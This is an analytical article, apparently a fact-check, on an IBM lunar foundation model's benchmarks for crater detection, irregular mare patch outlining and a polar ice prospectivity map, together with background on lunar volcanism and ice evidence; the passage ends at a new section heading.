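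Halving the training data barely lowers the model's accuracy. Its mAP falls by 0.004 with LoRA and not at all with full fine-tuning, while SwinV2-B's falls by 0.011. Fraccaro and colleagues take this as evidence that pretraining on the Moon reduces the need for labels. That is a reasonable reading, but kilometre-wide craters are one of the few features for which lunar scientists have plenty of labels. Robbins's catalogue covers the whole Moon, so a team could use a program to make 10,000 labelled tiles. The advantage would be more useful for features that nobody has catalogued, provided it carries over to them.

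The labels also limit what the test can measure. The developers made the boxes from catalogue positions instead of drawing them on the tiles, so a small misalignment between catalogue and photograph can make a good box fail at 0.75. Robbins also had several images and terrain maps to consult, while a detector may have to find the same crater in worse light. The model is meant to find uncatalogued craters, but if a detector finds one, the scoring program counts it as a false alarm.

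The test also provides almost no evidence of how well the model finds polar craters. At 82 degrees latitude, the Sun never rises more than about 9.5 degrees above the horizon, so the lighting rule effectively excludes both polar caps.

### Where "nearly 19%" comes from

IBM writes that at this scale the model "outperforms SwinV2-B by nearly 19% using just half the training data". The sentence doesn't name a measure. IBM Research repeats the claim in almost the same words, and Engadget reports it as 19 percent. The published scores allow nine comparisons between the LoRA version and SwinV2-B:

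| Measure | Both trained on half | Both trained on all | The model on half, SwinV2-B on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 9.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| AP@50 | 4.3% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| AP@75 | **18.9%** | 11.6% | 9.2% |

The only match is AP@75 with half the data, where the model scores 0.2214 and SwinV2-B scores 0.1862. That 18.9% gain is the largest in the table.

Both models had half the training data in this comparison, although the phrase "using just half the training data" suggests that SwinV2-B had twice as much. If SwinV2-B does get all the data, the lead is about 5% on mAP, the measure that the developers used to choose the best version of each network during training. That is about a quarter of the advertised figure, but it is still a good result, because the model beats its strongest competitor with half as many labelled images and the gap is larger than the spread between runs.

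All of these gains are also percentages of modest scores. The 18.9% gain is a rise of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The 1-metre test

No catalogue of craters a few metres wide could supply labels for narrow-angle images, so the developers made their own. They used six of the much-photographed sites, including the Apollo 17 landing site and the place where a used Apollo 15 rocket stage hit the Moon. According to Patil and colleagues, the developers laid out 35 square study areas, and people drew circles around the craters in each one in two rounds, using terrain models alongside the photographs. The developers then merged the circles, removed duplicates and cut the areas into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels.

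| Network | mAP | AP@50 | AP@75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.155 ± 0.009 | 0.459 | 0.109 |
| The model, LoRA | 0.154 ± 0.010 | 0.442 | 0.107 |
| DaViT-B | 0.150 ± 0.010 | 0.462 | 0.098 |
| The model, full fine-tuning | 0.146 ± 0.026 | 0.457 | 0.095 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.141 ± 0.004 | 0.437 | 0.090 |
| The model, frozen encoder | 0.130 ± 0.004 | 0.410 | 0.076 |
| Random-start control | 0.127 ± 0.015 | 0.363 | 0.082 |

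The model and SwinV2-B differ by 0.001, about a tenth of the spread between runs, so this is a tie, as Fraccaro and colleagues also say. In its announcement, IBM likewise claims only "comparable accuracy", but also greater efficiency and lower fine-tuning costs. LoRA does lower the cost of fine-tuning, but the developers used it only on their own model. SwinV2-B might cost just as little to fine-tune with LoRA.

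LoRA also looks safer at this scale. With full fine-tuning, the model's scores vary almost three times as much from seed to seed, so a single training run could easily produce a much worse detector.

Even the best network scores only 0.155, for several reasons. The average tile contains well over 100 labelled craters, many only a few pixels wide, so an error of one or two pixels is enough to fail the stricter thresholds. Some areas come from images at 5 metres per pixel, which are visibly blurred. Fraccaro and colleagues add that the labels are less clearly defined than those in Robbins's catalogue. Worn craters a few metres wide fade into the surrounding soil, and their rims are often hard to locate.

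The labelling rules may lower the scores further. People marked craters of every size on some tiles, but only those at least 10 metres wide on others. Patil and colleagues flag these tiles and warn users to allow for the difference. Unless the scoring does so, a correctly detected 6-metre crater counts as a false positive on a tile with the 10-metre minimum.

The two technical papers also describe this test set differently:

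| | Fraccaro and colleagues | Patil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 766 | 408 |
| Labelled craters | 97,104 | 57,611 |
| Training / validation / test tiles | 645 / 59 / 62 | 289 / 56 / 63 |
| Study areas per site | 4 to 6 | 5 to 9 |
| Width of a study area | 1,024 pixels | 1,024 metres |

Yet both papers report an mAP of 0.1552 ± 0.0086 for SwinV2-B and 0.1411 ± 0.0036 for ResNet-50. Networks trained on sets of such different sizes would hardly ever agree to four decimal places, so the papers are almost certainly reporting the same runs, which would mean that at least one describes the data incorrectly. The tie still holds, since all the networks had the same images, but anyone who downloads the data and tries to beat the published score can't be sure that the two results are comparable.

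Whichever description is right, the test set is small. If 35 study areas produced 408 tiles, the 63 test tiles come from about five areas. All six sites are within 21 degrees of the equator, so neither crater test includes polar ground.

### How far this is from a usable catalogue

Experts also disagree about craters. *Vision-Language Model for Accurate Crater Detection* (2026), a paper on a specialised detector, cites earlier work by Robbins and colleagues in which manual counts varied by up to 40%. No detector can fully agree with every expert if they differ that much, so some of the apparent errors in these tests may be due to uncertain labels.

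A 40% disagreement in crater counts affects age estimates more on younger ground. On a surface about a billion years old, the Neukum curve is almost a straight line, so counting 40% more craters raises the estimated age from 1 billion to 1.4 billion years. At 4 billion years, the curve is so steep that the same disagreement changes the estimate by only about 50 million years. Automatic counts could therefore be accurate enough to rank ancient highlands by age but too rough to date a young lava flow.

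Comparing the mAP of 0.258 with the 40% doesn't show how well the model does against a person. Human counters compare totals, in which one person's extra craters can cancel out the ones they missed. AP penalises both kinds of error and also checks the position of every box. A fair comparison would need a second expert to label the same test tiles, so that the developers could score that person's boxes the same way as the model's. Neither technical paper reports such a score.

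The scores also don't show how the model compares with the best crater-finding software. SwinV2-B, which IBM calls "state-of-the-art", is a general image network that the developers adapted with the same few hundred crater images as their own model. Other researchers have built detectors specifically for craters. *Vision-Language Model for Accurate Crater Detection* describes one by Tewari and colleagues that combines photographs with maps of height and slope. Fraccaro and colleagues mention two more in their review of earlier work but didn't run either on their test tiles. One is a network that finds craters in terrain heights, and the other, YOLOLens, sharpens the image to make small craters easier to detect. Scores from other papers would be hard to compare, since the images, crater sizes and rules for counting a detection as correct can all differ.

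To build a catalogue, scientists would also need results that mAP does not show. They have to choose a confidence level above which a detection enters the catalogue, and know what share of entries are false and what share of craters are missing at that level. They need both figures for each range of diameters, because a detector that misses mostly small craters would make a surface look younger than it is. And because the orbiter has photographed most places many times, they need a way to merge detections of the same crater from images with different lighting.

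For now, the model looks more useful as an assistant that could propose craters in a new region for a person to accept, correct or reject. This may be much faster than drawing them all from scratch, but the developers haven't yet measured how much time it would save.

### The new crater in IBM's picture

IBM Research illustrates crater detection with an image of many small craters outlined in blue and one in red. According to the caption, the red one is a new crater "detected after the crash of a SpaceX rocket". Engadget reports that the rocket was a Falcon 9 that hit the Moon on 5 August 2026, five weeks before the model's release.

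The object was the rocket's upper stage, which had drifted near the Earth and the Moon since launching the Blue Ghost 1 lander in January 2025, according to The Planetary Society's *LRO images of SpaceX’s Falcon 9 impact crater on the Moon*. Scientific American put its estimated speed at impact at 5,400 miles (about 8,700 kilometres) an hour. Astronomers had predicted the crash and roughly where it would happen. According to LROC's *Falcon 9 Impact!*, a report from the team behind the orbiter's cameras, controllers of South Korea's lunar orbiter, Danuri, pointed its camera at the predicted site a few hours after the crash and found the crater by comparing the new image with earlier ones. They passed the coordinates to the American team, which photographed the site on 11 August and measured a crater 18 metres wide and less than 3 metres deep, right beside another small one.

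IBM then gave the model an image of the site. Juan Bernabé-Moreno told Engadget that it "worked fantastically" and identified the new crater on the first attempt, even though the crater closely overlaps an older one. This is mildly encouraging, because a detector can easily draw one box around two overlapping craters. Conditions were otherwise favourable. The crater would be roughly 18 pixels wide at this scale, and the Sun was about 20 degrees above the horizon in the American team's images, well within the range of lighting in the developers' tests.

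The Danuri team had already found the crater, so the picture doesn't show that the model discovered it, or that the model can tell a new crater from an old one. In both published tests, the detector has a single category, "crater", and processes one photograph at a time. The label "new" presumably comes from a separate comparison with an earlier image or a list of known craters.

Finding new craters by comparing two photographs is much harder when nobody knows where to look. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the craters in each of two photographs of the same ground, taken a year apart, and its misses in one are unrelated to its misses in the other. On a tile with 140 old craters, it would miss 28 in the first photograph and find about 22 of those in the second, where they would look new. In practice, the detector would often miss the same faint craters both times, which would reduce the number,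 while a change in lighting could increase it. To show that the model can search for fresh impacts, the developers would have to run it on many pairs of images, some with known new craters and some without, and count its false alarms.

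## What can it tell us about the Moon's lava?

The developers tested the model on irregular mare patches, small volcanic features whose ages scientists dispute. After fine-tuning, the model outlined them about as accurately as the best general image networks. They did not test whether it can date the patches or map ordinary lava flows.

### The Moon's volcanic history

The Moon formed about 4.5 billion years ago. According to IBM Research, a deep ocean of magma then covered it for hundreds of millions of years. The top cooled into a crust, but parts of the interior stayed hot enough to melt. Large impacts dug basins in the crust, and later eruptions filled many of them with runny lava that hardened into basalt, a dark volcanic rock. These areas of basalt, called maria, cover about 17% of the surface, mostly on the side facing the Earth, according to *The lunar surface as a recorder of astrophysical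 processes*.

Laboratories can date basalt by measuring the radioactive decay of certain elements in it. *Two-billion-year-old volcanism on the Moon from Chang’e-5 basalts* summarises the dates for rocks from the American Apollo and Soviet Luna missions and for lunar meteorites. The dates range from about 4.4 billion to 2.8 billion years ago, with major pulses of eruptions 3.95–3.58 billion and 3.38–3.08 billion years ago. Crater counts suggested that some lava in Oceanus Procellarum, the largest mare, was only 2.2 to 1.2 billion years old, but nobody had a sample of that lava to check. China's Chang'e-5 mission brought samples back in 2020, and laboratories dated them to about 2 billion years ago.

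The decline in eruptions was uneven. *Surges in volcanic activity on the Moon about two billion years ago* estimates that the flow sampled by Chang'e-5 contains 473 to 894 cubic kilometres of basalt and that lava output rose again about two billion years ago. The heat source is still uncertain. Geologists had suspected rock rich in radioactive elements, which is common in that region, but *The source and thermal driver of young (<3.0 Ga) lunar volcanism* points out that the Chang'e-5 basalts contain very little of it.

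There is no evidence of large eruptions on the Moon in the last billion years or so. It is much smaller than Earth and loses heat faster, so lava less than 100 million years old would mean that some of its interior stayed hot far longer than geologists expect.

### Ina and similar features

The best-known irregular mare patch is Ina, a D-shaped hollow about 2 by 3 kilometres across. Scientists discovered it in photographs that Apollo 15 took from orbit in 1971. Smooth, bulbous mounds rise from its rough, blocky floor, and the whole feature looks surprisingly fresh.

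Sharper images from the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter revealed many more patches. Braden and colleagues listed 70 of them in 2014, all at least 100 metres long. Qiao, Head and colleagues extended the list to 91 in *Lunar Irregular Mare Patches (IMPs)* (2020). The largest is about 5 kilometres long, but just over half are shorter than 200 metres. Some have mounds like Ina's, while others are only pits. They also cluster, with 35 of the 91 in western Mare Tranquillitatis.

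The developers built their test from 2,623 outlines in a newer catalogue, *Clusters of Irregular Patches on the Moon* (Hargitai and Brož, 2024), which appeared in the journal *Icarus* in 2025. The catalogue presumably outlines each patch in a cluster, whereas the earlier lists often count a cluster once, so the larger number doesn't mean that scientists had found 2,500 new features like Ina.

### Are the patches young or ancient?

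Braden and colleagues argued that the patches come from eruptions within the last 100 million years, mainly because they have so few craters. Anderson, Bierhaus and colleagues give Ina's crater-count age as 33 million years, plus or minus 2 million. By the Neukum curve, a surface 3.5 billion years old should have about 170 times as many craters as one 33 million years old.

Geologists have to date a feature as small as Ina by counting small craters, which wear away. *Lava Tube Exploration with LunarLeaper* (2026) cites an estimate that a crater 100 metres wide lasts only about 100 million years. On old ground, small craters disappear about as fast as new ones form, so their number stops rising. A surface with fewer than that is either young or has lost craters in some other way. Wear also makes it hard to explain how the patches could be billions of years old and still have sharp edges and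 steep slopes.

Qiao and colleagues favour an ancient origin. They propose that the patches formed near the end of ordinary mare eruptions, when gas bubbles turned the remaining magma into foam. The foam pushed up through cracks in the solid crust above it and hardened into mounds of very porous rock. An impact into such rock uses much of its energy crushing the bubbles, so it leaves a smaller crater that soon becomes hard to recognise. Geologists who apply a curve calibrated on solid lava would get an age that is much too young.

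This could have a large effect, because small craters greatly outnumber large ones. Suppose craters become eight times rarer with each doubling of width. If every crater in the foam is half as wide as it would be in solid lava, only an eighth as many exceed any given size. To explain the full factor of 170 this way, the craters would have to be five or six times narrower. A smaller reduction would actually be enough, because ancient lava has also lost many of its small craters to wear.

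The patches' locations fit an ancient origin but don't rule out a recent one. Ina lies in the summit pit of an old volcano 22 kilometres wide and about 320 metres high. Of the 69 patches in or near dated lava, 60 are in lava between 3.0 and 3.73 billion years old. But most mare lava is about that old, so young patches scattered at random would also lie mostly in it. A feature can also be much younger than the lava around it. *LunarLeaper* describes steep-walled pits in the maria that probably formed when the roofs of old lava tunnels collapsed, long after the lava had hardened.

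Measurements of the patches themselves are also hard to interpret. According to *Water on The Moon, III. Volatiles & Activity* (2012), Ina's low floor has almost no craters, while the mounds have nearly as many as the surrounding mare. This would fit old mounds and a floor disturbed recently, perhaps by escaping gas, but is hard to reconcile with mounds only 33 million years old. *Low crater frequencies and low model ages in lunar maria* (2018) compares crater counts on two patches and three wrinkle ridges (folds in the lava plains) with counts on level ground nearby. It reports low counts but leaves open whether they result from wear or recent activity. The ridges formed without fresh lava covering the ground, so a low count there would show that few craters need not mean a recent eruption.

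Neither side has explained everything. Qiao and colleagues still list the patches' steep slopes and unusually fresh surfaces as open questions. Exposure to space has darkened these surfaces less than the ground around them. IBM Research writes in a picture caption that the outlined patch "is thought to contain some of the Moon's youngest volcanic rock", which reflects only one side of the dispute. IBM also calls the patches "changing regions", although even the youngest proposed ages are in the millions of years.

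### The outlining test

Each network labelled every pixel of an image as inside or outside a patch. The developers used 130 tiles from narrow-angle images, each 256 metres square, with 100 for training, 20 for validation and 10 for testing. The ten test tiles cover about 0.66 square kilometres in total, much less than Ina alone.

A network could label most pixels correctly in a tile with a small patch by finding no patch at all. Fraccaro and colleagues therefore trained the networks with a penalty based on overlap:

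Dice loss = 1 − 2 × shared area / (predicted area + labelled area).

The penalty is 0 for a perfect outline and 1 if the prediction misses the patch entirely. The main test score is IoU, the overlap measure from the crater tests, but here it compares the shapes of the patches instead of boxes.

| Network | IoU |
|---|---|
| The model, frozen encoder | 0.571 ± 0.011 |
| The model, full fine-tuning | 0.569 ± 0.011 |
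| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.569 ± 0.018 |
| DaViT-B | 0.562 ± 0.006 |
| The model, LoRA | 0.559 ± 0.014 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.556 ± 0.016 |
| SegFormer | 0.548 ± 0.010 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 0.515 ± 0.018 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.473 ± 0.011 |
| Random-start control | 0.314 ± 0.075 |

An IoU of 0.571 means that the predicted and labelled areas overlap on 57% of the total ground they cover. If both areas were the same size, about 73% of each would lie inside the other.

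Pretraining clearly helped, since the random-start control scored far lower than the pretrained versions. One hundred tiles are too few for the control to learn both how to interpret lunar images and what a patch looks like. But ConvNeXtV2-B, which was pretrained on everyday photographs, did as well as the lunar model, so the test doesn't show that lunar pretraining works better than ordinary pretraining for this task.

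The frozen encoder scored highest here, although it was among the weakest options for finding craters. Fraccaro and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples, which makes overfitting a greater risk. The result also means the model had already learned much of what it needed to recognise a patch. However, the frozen encoder beat full fine-tuning by only 0.002, so the test doesn't show that freezing is better.

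### Where IBM's "3%" comes from

IBM claims that the model "better captures the extent of the volcanic features" than SwinV2-B by 3%. This matches the frozen encoder's IoU of 0.571 against SwinV2-B's 0.556, a relative gain of 2.8%. The size of the lead depends on which version of the model and which competitor IBM chooses:

| Version of the model | IoU compared with SwinV2-B | IoU compared with ConvNeXtV2-B |
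|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | +2.8% | +0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | +2.5% | +0.1% |
| LoRA | +0.7% | −1.7% |

SwinV2-B was the third-best general image network on this task. IBM Research also describes LoRA as the model's fine-tuning method, but the LoRA version leads SwinV2-B by less than 1% here. IBM Research calls SwinV2-B a "task-specific Swin model", but the two networks designed for outlining are SegFormer and DeepLabV3+, which both scored lower.

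The 3% reflects a gap of 0.015, which is slightly less than the standard deviation of SwinV2-B's five runs. If the two networks were equally good, differences between seeds would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. Fraccaro and colleagues therefore call the leading models' results comparable. IBM's announcement also uses the phrase "comparable accuracy" in the sentence that gives the 3%.

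The test set has only ten tiles, so using different ones could easily change the order of the leading networks. The developers don't report whether they kept all the tiles from each cluster of patches in the same split. If they didn't, all the scores may be higher than they would be in a new region.

### Problems with the labels

IBM acknowledges that the labels are imperfect. The developers paired Hargitai and Brož's outlines with narrow-angle images. Many of these images have position errors, so an outline can lie tens of metres from its patch. The developers corrected some of the outlines by hand.

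Even a modest offset limits the score. Suppose a network perfectly outlines a square patch 100 metres wide, but the label is 20 metres too far to one side. The two shapes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square metres and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. For a patch 60 metres wide, the same offset gives an IoU of 0.50. Some of the networks' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels. The developers haven't measured how many offsets remain and suggest building a future test from images with more accurate positions.

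They also left out about 100 outlines that were too large for a 256-metre tile. Large patches are the best to date by counting craters because they have the most room for them. Users could cut a large patch into several tiles and join the predictions, but a tile from the middle of Ina might contain no edge, and the published scores don't show how well this approach would work.

In the examples Fraccaro and colleagues show, the model tends to draw patches slightly larger than the other networks do. This helped in one image, where the model found parts of a patch that the others missed, but larger outlines could also include ordinary mare. An extra 5 metres on every side of a patch 100 metres wide increases its area by 21%.

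### Outlining known patches and finding new ones

Each tile in the test appears to contain a known patch. A search for new patches would have to cover the maria, which span about 6.4 million square kilometres, or nearly 100 million tiles of this size. Almost none of those tiles would contain a patch. If the model wrongly reported a patch in one tile in a thousand, scientists would have to check about 100,000 false alarms, roughly 40 for every outline in the catalogue. The developers could estimate the real false-alarm rate by running the model on a large sample of mare without known patches.

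The test also has only one category, "patch", so the model doesn't learn to separate mounds from floor. Scientists would need that distinction to test whether mounds and floor have different ages, a question Qiao and colleagues leave open.

IBM Research says the model could help astronauts "investigate ancient lava flows". Mapping those flows is a different task from outlining small patches. Geologists separate one flow from another by tracing low steps at their edges and comparing their composition, often over hundreds of kilometres. The model was pretrained on wide-angle images and some mineral data, so it might be a useful starting point, but no published test covers mare flows, composition or age.

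### How outlines could help with dating

NASA's Michael Barker hopes that mapping the patches will help settle their ages. Accurate outlines could help by improving crater counts. An outline that is too large distorts a patch's crater density because it increases the area and can include craters on the older ground outside.

Most patches are too small to date individually, but geologists could combine the crater counts from many of them if they outlined every patch by the same rules. They could also check whether lava of a certain age has more patches than its area would predict. Software could speed up both studies if people corrected its outlines first.

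Even perfect outlines wouldn't settle the main dispute. Both sides agree that the patches have few craters, but they disagree about whether that is because the patches are young or because their rock is porous. Evidence about the rock itself could help. In *Constraining Formation Hypotheses for Irregular Mare Patches on the Moon*, Vannier, Horgan and colleagues (2024) look for it in the spectrum of sunlight that the patches reflect. The greyscale images in the developers' test can't provide that information.

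Dating a rock from Ina would be the most direct test. In 2023, NASA selected a set of instruments called DIMPLE to do this on the Moon. The Southwest Research Institute, which leads the project, put the cost at $50 million (SwRI, 2023). A lander and rover will carry the instruments, which will collect samples and measure how much of the radioactive rubidium in them has decayed into strontium. The two proposed ages for Ina, 33 million and about 3.5 billion years, differ by a factor of about 100, so even a rough date could show which is closer.

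## What is known about lunar ice, and what does the map behind the ice test show?

There is good evidence of water ice near the Moon's poles, but estimates of its amount and location differ widely. The developers therefore had no map of confirmed ice to test the model against. Instead, they used prospectivity scores, which reflect expert judgement about where ice is most likely in the top metre of soil. The scores are based on the work of Coyan, Siegler and colleagues (2025) in *Prospectivity modeling of the NASA VIPER landing site at Mons Mouton*.

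### Hydrogen, a plume and surface frost

Neutron counts cover the largest area. Cosmic rays knock neutrons out of atoms in the lunar soil, and some escape into space. A hydrogen nucleus has almost the same mass as a neutron, so a collision can slow the neutron sharply. Where the soil contains more hydrogen, fewer medium-energy neutrons reach an orbiting detector. NASA's Lunar Prospector found fewer of these neutrons near both poles in 1998 and 1999, and Patil and colleagues include the resulting hydrogen map in SomBench.

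The counts reveal hydrogen to a depth of tens of centimetres, but they can't show whether it belongs to water. Some may have come from the solar wind, the stream of particles from the Sun, and lodged in the soil grains. The map's pixels are also 15 kilometres across, too large to show how water is distributed within them. If the soil in one pixel averages 1% water, the water could be spread evenly, or a tenth of the area could contain 10% and the rest none. Scientists first estimated that the icy ground near the north pole covered 10,000 to 50,000 square kilometres, then revised this to about 1,850 square kilometres of more concentrated deposits.

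More direct evidence came in October 2009, when NASA crashed a used rocket stage into Cabeus, a crater near the south pole, and a spacecraft called LCROSS followed it down and analysed the debris. Universe Today reports signs of hydroxyl, a fragment of the water molecule, and a water concentration of roughly 6% in the impact area. At that concentration, a cubic metre of soil weighing 1.6 tonnes would contain almost 100 litres of water. But this result comes from one place, and scientists had to infer the composition of the ground from a brief plume.

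IBM Research also mentions water that NASA's SOFIA observatory found on grains of lunar dust. This water isn't ice, and the upper estimate is a 12-ounce bottle (about 0.35 litres) per cubic metre, less than 1/250 of the amount at Cabeus.

Infrared light can reveal ice itself, because ice absorbs particular wavelengths. The Moon Mineralogy Mapper, an American instrument on India's Chandrayaan-1 orbiter, recorded this absorption pattern in faint light scattered into permanently shadowed regions. Researchers have used its data to list 169 such regions with surface ice near the south pole. *LAMP Water Detections* reports that an ultraviolet instrument on the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has also found signs of frost. Both instruments sense only the top of the soil, so they cannot show whether there is more ice beneath a thin frost, and they could miss a thick deposit under a few centimetres of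 dry dust.

Recent work may make the infrared evidence easier to interpret. The magazine Spectroscopy (2025) reports that three of ice's absorption bands deepen rapidly as ice rises from 0 to 5% of the soil by weight, so instruments could detect even small amounts. Visible brightness also increases steadily up to 50% ice, which might help scientists estimate quantities. The magazine names Lunar Trailblazer as one mission that could benefit, but NASA lost contact with that orbiter a day after its launch in February 2025.

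### Where the figure of 600 million tonnes comes from

The radar evidence for lunar ice is weaker than IBM Research makes it sound. It says that a NASA radar on Chandrayaan-1 detected ice in 40 small craters near the north pole in 2008, and that NASA estimated the amount of water at 600 million tonnes.

The radar sends out waves whose electric field rotates in one direction. A single reflection from smooth ground reverses the rotation. Waves that scatter repeatedly inside a body of ice can return with their original rotation. Scientists compare the two kinds of echo with the circular polarisation ratio:

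ratio = power returned with the original rotation / power returned with the opposite rotation.

Smooth, dry ground has a ratio well below 1. Thick ice can raise it above 1, but so can rough ground. If a wave bounces off the soil and then off the side of a boulder, its rotation reverses twice and returns to its original direction. Patil and colleagues therefore warn that a high ratio alone doesn't show that ice is present.

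The tonnage also depends on how thick and pure the ice is. Divided evenly, 600 million tonnes would be 15 million tonnes per crater, enough for a layer of pure ice 2 metres thick and about 3 kilometres across. The radar ratio does not show that such a layer exists, so the total is best understood as an early estimate of what the craters could hold if ice caused the signal. In SomBench, Patil and colleagues use newer radar maps mainly for information about ground texture, to be interpreted alongside temperature and lighting.

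### How deep ice has to be to last

Because detections are so patchy, scientists also calculate where ice would survive if it ever arrived. In the near-vacuum at the Moon's surface, ice exposed to warmth turns directly into vapour, a process called sublimation. The rate at which bare ice disappears into a vacuum is approximately

E = p(T) × √(m / (2πkT)),

where E is the mass lost per square metre per second, T is the temperature above absolute zero, p(T) is the vapour pressure of ice at that temperature, m is the mass of a water molecule and k is Boltzmann's constant. Vapour pressure rises so steeply that a few degrees make an enormous difference:

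| Temperature | Bare ice lost in a billion years |
|---|---|
| −173 °C | about 0.7 mm |
| −163 °C | about 16 cm |
| −153 °C | about 14 m |

Ice can also last underground where the surface gets too warm for it. Lunar soil conducts heat so poorly that the daily temperature swing almost disappears within about a metre and a half of the surface. The soil also slows escaping vapour. The ice-stability depth is the shallowest depth at which ice would survive for geologically long periods. It is zero in the coldest shadows, while in warmer places ice may not be stable anywhere in the top metre.

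*The seismic signature of lunar ice* describes a temperature model of Mons Mouton, a mountain near the south pole. The model divides the terrain into triangles and traces the radiation that passes between them, because a sunlit crater wall can warm a floor that never gets direct sunlight. It calculates the temperature of 100 layers of soil beneath each triangle, down to a depth of 1.5 metres. Large areas are cold enough in the model for ice to last, but water may never have reached them, or later impacts may have destroyed the ice.

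### The eight inputs

Coyan and colleagues made their map for Mons Mouton because NASA plans to send its VIPER rover (Volatiles Investigating Polar Exploration Rover) there. The version in SomBench extends to all ground within 10 degrees of latitude of either pole, an area of about 576,000 square kilometres. At 240 metres per pixel, that is about 10 million pixels.

Patil and colleagues list the eight inputs and explain in general terms why each group is relevant:

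| Input | What it records | Why it may matter |
|---|---|---|
| Ice-stability depth | How deep ice must be to last | A small depth leaves more of the top metre cold enough for ice |
| Maximum temperature | The highest temperature the surface reaches | Brief heating can remove exposed ice |
| Permanent shadow | Whether direct sunlight ever reaches the ground | Shadowed ground can trap water vapour |
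| Slope | How steep the ground is | Steepness affects sunlight and the movement of soil |
| Aspect | Which way the slope faces | Slopes facing the pole usually receive less sunlight |
| Curvature | Whether the ground is hollow or bulging | Hollows can be shadier and collect loose soil |
| Distance to shadow | How far away the nearest permanent shadow is | Nearby shadows could supply icy soil |
| Density of shadow | How much of the surrounding area is in permanent shadow | More shadow means more possible sources |

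The last two inputs allow for ice outside permanent shadow. An impact on a shadowed crater floor might throw icy soil onto the surrounding ground, where the ice could survive if buried deeply enough. Patil and colleagues call this a possible "halo" effect.

Software finds permanent shadow by using a terrain model to calculate the height of the horizon in every direction, then checking whether any part of the Sun ever rises above it. The check covers long periods because the Sun's path in the lunar sky changes slowly. Slope, aspect and curvature come from terrain heights, while the temperature maps require a thermal model adjusted to match measurements from orbit.

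None of the eight inputs is a detection of water, and they leave out the neutron counts, the Cabeus impact, the infrared signs of frost and the radar echoes. Scientists could therefore compare the map with those observations as a partial check, although each has the weaknesses described above. A neutron pixel covers about 3,900 pixels of the ice map, and an infrared detection applies only to the surface.

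The inputs also overlap heavily. A deep crater near a pole is likely to have permanent shadow, low temperatures and a small ice-stability depth, all for the same reason, so agreement among the eight maps is much weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent measurements. Patil and colleagues argue for including permanent shadow separately because it may matter in ways that modelled temperature does not capture. Fraccaro and colleagues found that adding ice-stability depth to slope and aspect reduced the model's error from about 0.20 to 0.04, which suggests that ice-stability depth provides much of the information.

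The new map doesn't use the age of the ground, although older ground has had more time to collect ice. An earlier map, described in *Moon Ice Favorability Index South Pole 591mp* (Cannon, 2020), favours places that are older, where ice is stable at shallow depths and a high proportion of the ground is cold and shadowed. It was designed to find promising mining sites and, like the new map, doesn't use surface detections of ice. A thesis on the VIPER site, *Ejecta Stratigraphy Modeling of the NASA/VIPER Exploration Zone at Mons Mouton*, estimates that impacts deposited the top metre of ground there within the last billion years or so. Ice much older than that could therefore lie deeper than the new map covers, even where the map's score is low.

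### Combining the inputs into one score

The US Geological Survey (USGS) says the team used fuzzy logic because data from near the lunar poles are relatively scarce. Geologists looking for gold on Earth can compare maps of rock and soil with the positions of known deposits, then use statistics to decide which features matter, but there are too few confirmed ice deposits near the lunar poles to do that. With fuzzy logic, experts choose rules for how favourable each measurement is, and software applies them to every pixel. USGS calls this an artificial-intelligence technique, but it doesn't require any training.

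Fraccaro and colleagues describe the result as a "knowledge-driven fuzzy overlay" but don't give its rules, weights or formula. The example below therefore uses a common type of fuzzy overlay, with invented rules, weights and pixel values, to show how such a map works. It doesn't reproduce the calculation by Coyan and colleagues.

The first step is to convert each measurement into a favourability between 0 and 1. For an ice-stability depth of d metres, the rule might be

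favourability = 1 / (1 + (d / 0.5)²).

This gives 1 at the surface, 0.5 at half a metre and 0.2 at one metre. Fuzzy logic allows this gradual change, whereas ordinary logic would require an expert to choose a cutoff, such as 0.5 metres, and treat 0.49 and 0.51 metres as opposites. For a yes-or-no input such as permanent shadow, the expert chooses two values, here 1 inside the shadow and 0.4 outside.

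The second step is to multiply each favourability by a weight, which limits how high that input can score. Suppose our pixel lies on a gentle, pole-facing slope just outside a shadowed crater:

| Input | Invented pixel value | Favourability | Weight | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice-stability depth | 0.25 m | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Maximum temperature | −130 °C | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Permanent shadow | outside | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
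| Slope | 8° | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Aspect | faces the pole | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Curvature | slightly hollow | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Distance to shadow | 300 m | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Density of shadow | 20% of nearby ground | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.42 |

The software then combines the weighted values, f₁ to f₈, in two ways:

P = f₁ × f₂ × … × f₈

S = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f₈).

P is a pessimistic combination, since one low value pulls it down and a single zero makes it zero. S is optimistic, since one high value brings it close to 1. For this pixel, P is 0.0029 and S is 0.998. A formula called fuzzy gamma produces a compromise:

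score = S^γ × P^(1 − γ).

The expert chooses γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the score is

0.998^0.9 × 0.0029^0.1 = 0.56.

If the expert chooses 0.8 instead, the same pixel scores 0.31, and with 0.95 it scores 0.75, even though the ground is the same. A score of 0.56 therefore doesn't mean that there is a 56% chance of ice or that the soil is 56% ice. Maps like this are more useful for ranking places scored by the same rules than for predicting quantities.

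The published map groups its scores into four classes. Dark blue marks highly prospective ground, light blue favourable, yellow permissive and red nonprospective, according to a figure caption reproduced by Cowing (2025) in *Astrochemistry*. IBM Research's own ice picture uses a different colour scheme, with yellow and white marking the more favourable areas. USGS reports that the highly prospective places near the VIPER site include the bases of Jaci, Masina and Dawa craters.

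USGS calls the map the first mineral prospectivity map of another world. Cannon's ice map came out five years earlier, so the claim depends on what counts as a prospectivity map. Coyan describes the advance more narrowly, as the first use of these Earth-based methods to map potential resources on another celestial body.

### How VIPER could test the map

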